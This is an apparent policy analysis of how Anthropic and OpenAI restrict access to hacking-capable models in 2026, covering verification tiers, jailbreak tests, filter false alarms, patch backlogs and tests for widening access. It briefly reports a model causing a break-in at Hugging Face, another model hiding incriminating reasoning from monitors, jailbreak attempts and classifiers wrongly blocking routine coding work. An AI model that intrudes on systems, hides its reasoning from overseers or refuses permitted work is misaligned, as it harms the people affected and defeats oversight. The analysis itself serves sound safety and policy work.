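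- **Specialized Access** adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with protection against malware.

Applicants attest that they have these controls, so Anthropic partly depends on their honesty and competence.

A criminal with a valid passport would pass an identity check, so the higher tiers also require evidence of defensive work. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must document the company's security programme and name the team's leader. It must also provide professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. A record of past work is harder to fake than a statement of good intentions, though a new team may not have one.

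Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. Some honest defenders will fail this test because of their country's laws, which they can't change. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which is reasonable because such customers may want to exploit security flaws rather than fix them.

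Identity checks could also make emergency restrictions less disruptive. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Checking every Fable user's nationality would have avoided that, but Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from all its ordinary customers.

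Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Meanwhile, it gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier. A company that applies only after a break-in may still get the abilities it needs too late.

### Permitted work and permitted targets

All of Anthropic's tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it. The ban on denial-of-service attacks seems to apply even to a bank testing its own website. OpenAI's policy depends more on permission. It prohibits breaking into a system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. When OpenAI described its tiers in May, it said its safeguards still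 blocked vetted users from stealing login details, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

Both companies limit targets to systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Anthropic also requires red teams inside companies and governments to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The model has no way to check this confirmation. A network rule that lets the model reach only the test systems is stronger than a user's promise, because it also protects other systems when an honest user types the wrong address.

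Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to use Mythos for its customers needs separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model, and the customer gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

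OpenAI bars resale and has a separate programme for security firms. OpenAI promises in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that the approved partner keeps control of the model. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include an agreed testing scope, logging and human oversight.

### Logs, review and disclosure

Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. A harmful project may consist of many requests that each look harmless, so the company needs a record of them to recognise it. Anthropic doesn't use these records for training, logs every time a person looks at them, and deletes them after that period in almost all cases.

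For a bank that tests its payment system, this means leaving a month of notes about unfixed flaws with another company. Anyone who broke into the logs could learn where to attack. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. That seems a good compromise if the safety checks still work there.

Anthropic's programme also requires, by default, that people can review automatic warnings. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't support this yet, so customers there need an exemption to join. OpenAI tells organisations to decide before they start who will run their first job and who will review it. It also wants people involved in important findings and repairs.

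The rules on disclosing findings are much looser. In May, Anthropic told Project Glasswing's partners that they could share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Neither Anthropic's guide to its verification programme nor OpenAI's overview of Daybreak includes a duty to report flaws in other people's software. A company could therefore find a serious flaw in a shared library, repair its own copy and leave the library's other users exposed.

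Developers should require users to report such flaws privately to the maintainer within a few days, with the usual deadline for making them public. This requirement need not cover flaws in a user's own internal systems, since nobody else can fix them.

### Losing access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation. It can remove an organisation for serving customers without approval. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

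OpenAI's responses are more graduated. In late 2025, it said it could block an answer, send the request to a weaker model or escalate the case, depending partly on how severe the behaviour was and whether it was repeated. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said it had also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Graduated responses are better when the evidence is uncertain, because a mistake does less damage.

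Developers also need a way to correct mistakes. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported losing access after more than a month because of a fault the company had confirmed. The user reapplied as instructed, and the system found them ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. This is one person's account, and the second decision may have had a good reason. But a defender who depends on the model should at least be able to reach someone who can fix an error.

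### How well the safeguards hold

OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI chose the tests, and its filters and account monitoring add further protection, so 8.5% is not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

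At these rates, repeated attempts make success much more likely. If an attacker made ten independent attempts with an 8.5% chance each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can restrict an account that keeps trying. Good monitoring could therefore stop an attacker after the first few failures, even if a later attempt would have succeeded.

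Fable 5 has had more outside testing. One of Anthropic's partners sent it single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, also produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. That partial success deserves more weight than the partner's result, because developers have been able to prepare for public techniques and real attackers can invent new ones.

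The jailbreak behind the June export order came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic's later tests found that even the small Haiku 4.5 could produce the one exploit demonstrated with the jailbreak. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with Astra's 91.5%, since a known technique is much easier to block than one nobody has reported. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

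Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. With an agreed scale, the company and the government could have discussed something more specific in June than whether a jailbreak existed.

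### Why most alarms are false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when few requests are malicious. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and 0.1% of them are malicious. The filter detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
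| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, which is 8.7%. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the malicious share of requests, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Detecting every malicious request would raise the result only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one.

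If a reviewer needed five minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 912 hours a day, or 114 people working eight-hour days. Looking at accounts instead of single requests reduces false alarms. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. The errors aren't independent for security professionals, because their ordinary work looks like hacking, so they would collect many flags and appear to be the worst offenders.

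Verifying users can remove much of this problem. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,990 false alarms come from security professionals, and the developer verifies the users who caused 6,000 of these and stops flagging their permitted work. About 19% of the remaining flags are then correct, and reviewing them takes 51 people instead of 114.

However, some malicious people will pass the checks. If ten of the 1,000 malicious requests come from verified accounts and no longer face the filter, about 60 get through each day instead of 50. Avoiding 6,000 interruptions may justify that increase for ordinary requests to analyse malware, but it may not for requests for a working exploit against a power grid. The filters on the most dangerous requests should therefore stay on even for verified users.

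A flag on a verified user is also less likely to be correct, because fewer of these users are malicious. If only one in 10,000 of their requests were malicious and the original filter still applied, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. A developer that suspended verified accounts after a single flag would nearly always suspend a defender. It should review the user's work before suspending the account, unless the flagged action could do immediate and serious harm.

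### What wrongly blocked work costs

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added after the June order flagged routine programming and debugging even more often.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) gives an example from an earlier model. In April, he asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The safeguards blocked the request.

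If each of the 9,990 false alarms in the example delayed someone by ten minutes, users would lose 1,665 hours a day. Most customers would notice nothing, but someone repairing a server during an attack might lose a critical hour. Passing a flagged request to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing it, since they still get an answer.

Blocked users may also leave. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If they move to an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer can monitor their work.

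With its September release, Anthropic expected some users to see about 60% fewer security interventions per session. In the example, 60% fewer flags would raise the share of flags that are correct from 8.7% to 22%, provided that the filter still caught all 950 malicious requests. Developers should publish the change in interventions together with the change in attacks caught, because a filter can also interrupt fewer people by missing more attacks.

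### Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement and had been using it since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Information from an earlier leak helped them locate the model (Fortune, 2026).

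The evidence is fairly strong, since the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond those systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, so the known harm was small. But Anthropic had restricted the model to keep it from unvetted people, and some apparently had access for at least two weeks.

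The number of partners is a poor measure of how many people can reach a model. Contractors who test the model need the same checks as customers, and their access should end when their work does. A physical security key would stop someone who had stolen a password, but not an employee who lets friends use an account. Company-controlled devices, approved network addresses and alerts about unusual use protect better against account sharing.

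### Conditions on the model's own conduct

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, not through a customer. Checking users can't prevent this kind of accident, so the conditions of access now also cover the model's conduct.

OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for a customer. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action before continuing, but a task that runs through another company's software stops. Here too, if real misconduct is rare, most of the alarms can be false.

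In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Some of the drop in flags might therefore be due to undetected misconduct, though Astra also behaved better in other tests. Limiting which systems the model can reach is a useful second protection because it works even when the model's reasoning shows no sign of misconduct.

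## Deciding when to widen access

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that users install fixes before attackers get a comparable model. A developer considering wider access therefore needs to estimate how soon attackers will catch up and how quickly maintainers are writing fixes and users are installing them. The developer can do little to slow its rivals, but it can speed up the fixes by giving access to people who write patches or by paying for more patches.

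### How soon attackers catch up

Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI was quicker. It released GPT-5.5 just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came close to the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, though not to the version that partners received. By September, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Mythos 5 on long attack scenarios. OpenAI therefore took between two weeks and five months to catch up, depending on the test and the checkpoint.

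Both of OpenAI's models run behind filters on computers that the company controls or supervises, so their release did not give every criminal access to their hacking ability. Criminals will have that access when an open-weight model reaches the same level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has the newest measurement of an open-weight model's hacking ability. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures, it did about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

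AISI put the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. Barry reached a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's cyber index. The best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

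Those who joined later had a shorter head start. If the head start is measured by Kimi's results on the ranges, Anthropic's first partners had at most seven or eight months. The organisations that Anthropic began adding on 2 June had five or six months, and a maintainer who got Mythos through the expanded verification programme in October had one or two.

This is less time than the April estimates implied. Stamos had put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind, and adding Epoch AI's seven-month lead for Mythos Preview meant that an open-weight model would match it in May 2027 at the earliest. On the cyber ranges, Kimi did so about six months before that. Perhaps open-weight developers copied whatever caused the jump, or perhaps the comparison overstates Kimi's ability. Much of Mythos Preview's lead was in writing exploits for software such as browsers, while the ranges test attacks on simulated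 networks. Nobody has yet run Kimi on ExploitGym or something harder, so defenders may still have some of their lead in exploit writing.

Each stronger model also creates a new head start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, so if open-weight models continue to lag by 4 to 7 months, they will match it between March and June 2027. Someone could end that head start sooner by stealing the model, and a developer can't forecast a theft from a trend line.

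### From a finding to an installed fix

A finding begins as a candidate, which is a crash or suspected flaw that the model reports. In Anthropic's programme for open-source software, an outside security firm then tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer reads the report and, if they decide to act, writes and releases a patch. Under the usual convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes first. Users are supposed to install the patch before then.

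The last step, getting the patch onto devices, can take a long time. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have patched it, but a device is safe only after its manufacturer has built the new version into an update and the owner has installed it.

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts the open-source findings that have reached each stage. These are the totals for 2 November, covering Mythos and other Claude models:

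| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

A row is not always a subset of the one above it, because only 1,862 of the reported findings had gone through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of those may be false. Thousands of confirmed findings had not reached maintainers through the review route, partly because some were duplicates and the reviewers had no time to report others.

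Patching is slower than human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. Review does limit how fast reports reach maintainers, but maintainers release patches more slowly than they receive reports. Openwall (2026), a security project that runs mailing lists, quoted the dashboard's totals for 22 May as 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 5.4 months, Anthropic's models added about 2,800 candidates a month, Anthropic and its reviewers sent about 650 reports a month, and maintainers released about 100 patches a month.

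Patches come later than reports, so some of the gap will close. But even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports in more than five months. The true share must be lower, since some of the patches were for later reports. However, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without review, and some of these may describe flaws that don't exist and so need no patch.

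As of May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic reported that month that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out the flaws still waiting, so it describes the quick cases. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

### The dispute over the fix count

Critics count far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind the dashboard. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings but just 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, called these figures damning.

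*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only the entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of safety, because a fix protects users just as well when the maintainers don't answer the report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave the dashboard's count as 421 patches in September, so maintainers released about 200 more in the two months in which the ledger gained 15. Patches have continued at a slow pace of roughly 100 a month since May.

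VulnCheck also misread a rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's earlier article provides better evidence for VulnCheck's worry, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers can find the same flaw during the wait, attackers can find it too.

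The open-source dashboard tracks only about 4% of the flaws found. Partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans up to October. Anthropic has published no matching count of the partners' fixes, and Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't see what a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs in its own products.

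Partners probably patch a much larger share of their flaws than open-source maintainers, who have patched 12% of those reported. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic says this is because companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

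In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The first complaint was premature, since the 90-day period had not ended for most reports. The second still applies to the partners' fixes, which are the main benefit of the head start. Anthropic could publish the total number of these fixes without revealing any of the flaws.

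### More finders or more fixers

A hypothetical example shows why it matters more who gets access next than how many do. Suppose defenders have confirmed 2,000 flaws and maintainers fix 150 a month. After six months, 55% are still open, and after twelve months, 10% are. If attackers catch up after six months, they can still exploit more than half of the flaws.

Suppose the developer admits more users who search for flaws but don't fix any, and these users add 300 findings a month. The table also shows what happens if the developer doubles the number of fixes, with and without the extra findings.

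| New findings a month | Fixes a month | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1,100 (55%) | 200 (10%) |
| 300 | 150 | 2,900 (76%) | 3,800 (68%) |
| 300 | 300 | 2,000 (53%) | 2,000 (36%) |
| 0 | 300 | 200 (10%) | 0 |

Doubling the rate of fixes during a six-month head start achieves as much as extending the head start to twelve months, and a developer can pay for the extra fixes.

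The rise from 55% to 76% does not in itself mean that users are less safe, because the extra flaws were in the software before anyone found them. If these flaws are more dangerous than those already known and maintainers fix the worst first, the same number of patches may even leave users safer. The harm comes from the time maintainers spend on new reports. Suppose a fix takes one working day, checking a report takes a quarter of a day, and the same people do both. Then 300 new reports a month take up 75 working days, monthly fixes fall from 150 to 75, and after six months maintainers have closed 450 flaws instead of 900.

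Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only as public issues, because of what they called an "avalanche" of reports. Public reports are quicker to deal with, but attackers can read them before there is a fix.

Accurate severity ratings would help maintainers choose what to fix first, but Claude still rated too many flaws as urgent. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

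Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes *OSS Scanner*, an attempt to get round the shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up receive the model's reports as soon as the scan is done, with no human check. The terms recommend the service only for projects that already keep up with their verified serious reports. This limit is sensible because the service leaves the checking to the people who write the patches. By VulnCheck's count, 34 reports on curl had been published by early November. Maintainers had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor ones, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

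Installing patches adds to the wait. If users in the example take two months to install each patch, only the fixes from the first four months protect them by the end of the sixth. That is 600 flaws, or 30%, which leaves 70% open to attack instead of 55%. AI-written patches could speed up the earlier stages, but The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that such patches can introduce new security risks, so somebody still has to review them.

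### How the companies widened access in 2026

| Change | Who gained access | Condition the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, February to September | Growing numbers of defenders, reaching 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces | Checks on identity and purpose |
| Project Glasswing, 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Each had to meet security requirements |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 9 June | Glasswing partners; the public, with filters | Strong safeguards for the public version |
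| Mythos 5 in Claude Security, 21 August | Business customers | Users receive findings and suggested patches, without direct use of the model |
| Cyber Verification Program, 6 October | Qualifying security professionals | Stricter checks for each higher tier |
| GPT-6 Cyber, from 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers, then all of them | Approval for Red, then a wait of some weeks |

None of these conditions is based on how many flaws defenders had fixed. The closest thing to a timetable is OpenAI's plan, reported by Shao, to open GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers "over the coming weeks". A few weeks with a small group is enough time to discover a broken filter or a shared account, but far too little for maintainers to fix hundreds of Linux flaws.

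Customers of Claude Security can't prompt Mythos 5 themselves, so the August step was less risky than it might seem. The product scans the customer's own code, and a person must approve every patch. This is a good early way to widen access because it reaches people who can fix their own software.

Anthropic's public release in June is harder to explain. On 22 May, the company wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. It repeated on 2 June that it had yet to develop them, but released Fable 5 a week later. It probably settled for filters that block a lot of harmless work, which are easier to build than precise ones. In April, it had also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which gave it some practice. But Anthropic had not published the standard its safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell whether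 the filters had improved or the standard had dropped.

In late November, Anthropic instead delayed wider access. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

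The pause is good evidence that safeguards can delay a launch at Anthropic, since it pushed back products the company wanted to sell. It also shows how quickly a passing test result becomes outdated. In October, Anthropic had tested its filters on 50 attack tasks from CyScenarioBench using Claude Opus 5.5. The filters blocked all 50 at the first prompt for users without special access. They blocked 46 at the Defense tier and none at the Red Team tier, as intended. Even blocking all 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%, and an attacker who disguises a request would probably get through more often than that.

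### Four possible tests

A fixed date is the simplest test. The developer announces on the first day that access will widen after, say, six months, much as security researchers publish a flaw after 90 days. Defenders can plan around the date, and the developer can't keep its favoured customers ahead indefinitely by finding new reasons to wait. But the patches may not be ready by then, or the filters may not work. The developer should therefore use the date as a deadline for publicly announcing and explaining its decision, rather than widening access automatically.

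Waiting until defenders have fixed a certain share of flaws comes closest to the purpose of the head start. But the share depends on how hard people look. If the target is half of 2,000 findings and maintainers fix 150 a month, they reach it in under seven months. If the developer then finds another 1,000 flaws, reaching the target takes ten months, which gives a developer who wants to widen access sooner a reason to stop searching. The developer should instead set the list in advance, for instance all confirmed serious flaws reported in the first three months, and count installed patches where possible. The list should also leave out flaws that maintainers have decided not to repair, because one abandoned project could otherwise delay wider access.

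The list should give more weight to the flaws that attackers would use. VulnCheck has tracked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in a file server. The rest may have been of little use to attackers, or patches may have arrived in time. A simple count gives a minor crash in an image viewer the same weight as a flaw that lets attackers into a bank's systems.

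Safeguard performance is the natural test for a public release. If the filters reliably stop attacks, the developer can release the model while many software flaws are still unpatched, and small companies don't have to wait for approval to use it. A developer should set the required result before testing, let outsiders try to break the filters with unpublished techniques, and repeat the tests for each stronger model. This test can't help a developer decide whether to widen the upper tiers, where the filters are off by design. For those tiers, the developer has to rely on its checks of users and on the users' ability to fix flaws.

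The remaining test should be whether an independent evaluation has found that people can use an equally capable model without safeguards. Once attackers have such a model, a developer's restrictions mostly hurt defenders. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 did not meet this test because the model had filters, and a developer that treated it as permission would be letting its least careful competitor set its release schedule. AISI's comparison of Kimi and Mythos 5 is the first good candidate for such a finding. It makes a reasonable case for giving many more defenders Mythos 5, at least for testing their networks. It does not support releasing Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber without filters, since both are newer and nobody has shown that an open-weight model matches them.

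A developer can use these tests together. It could give patch-only products to anyone who can prove ownership of the code, admit more vetted users once they show they can repair what they find, and release the model to the public when the safeguards pass. If an independent evaluator finds that attackers have caught up, the developer should immediately speed up the first two steps, but it should still not accept weak filters on a stronger model.

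### Whether waiting only postpones the harm

Holding a model back can reduce the total damage, even if attackers eventually get the same abilities, if defenders use the time to patch flaws. Some people object that a delay changes only the date of the damage, which would be true if defenders did nothing in the meantime. In the invented example, six months of repairs leave attackers with 1,100 known flaws instead of 2,000. Companies that scan new code before releasing it also add fewer flaws for attackers to find later.

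The objection is stronger for software that nobody is repairing. Another month's delay does nothing for a device whose maker has gone out of business, and very little for a project that has stopped answering reports. The open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard received 629 patches in the first seven months. That is useful but hardly enough on its own to justify keeping a model from everyone else, so the case for the delay depends mainly on the partners' unpublished repairs.

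Events in October suggest what the alternative could look like. Security workers named the month "Black October" after a rush of critical disclosures, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, that badly stretched the people who respond to such emergencies. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier confidence about open models, but also thought the strain might mean that the system was working, as more people joined the effort to patch the internet. Both readings are plausible. The disclosures were not themselves attacks, and many of the flaws had probably been dangerous for years without anyone noticing.

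### Whether competition brings release too early

The opposite objection is that companies will always find a reason to release, because they lose customers to rivals each month they wait. Anthropic's quick change of position between 2 and 9 June supports this suspicion, as does OpenAI's release of Astra two days after it announced the Critical rating. The November pause and the continued restriction of GPT-6 Cyber count against it, although OpenAI loses fewer sales by restricting a specialised model than Anthropic does by holding back a general one.

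Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can use competition to spread a careful practice by adopting it and letting job candidates and customers press its rivals to do the same. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may work for practices that people can see, such as admitting outside evaluators, but it works less well for a release standard that only the company knows, because nobody can press a rival to match it. Amodei does not rely on competition alone and also wants legislation that would apply to every frontier developer.

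Until there is such a law, a developer can limit the pressure on itself by publishing its test for widening access before it knows whether the model will pass. Someone outside the sales team should declare the result. The developer should then widen access in small steps, because closing accounts won't take back exploits that users already have.
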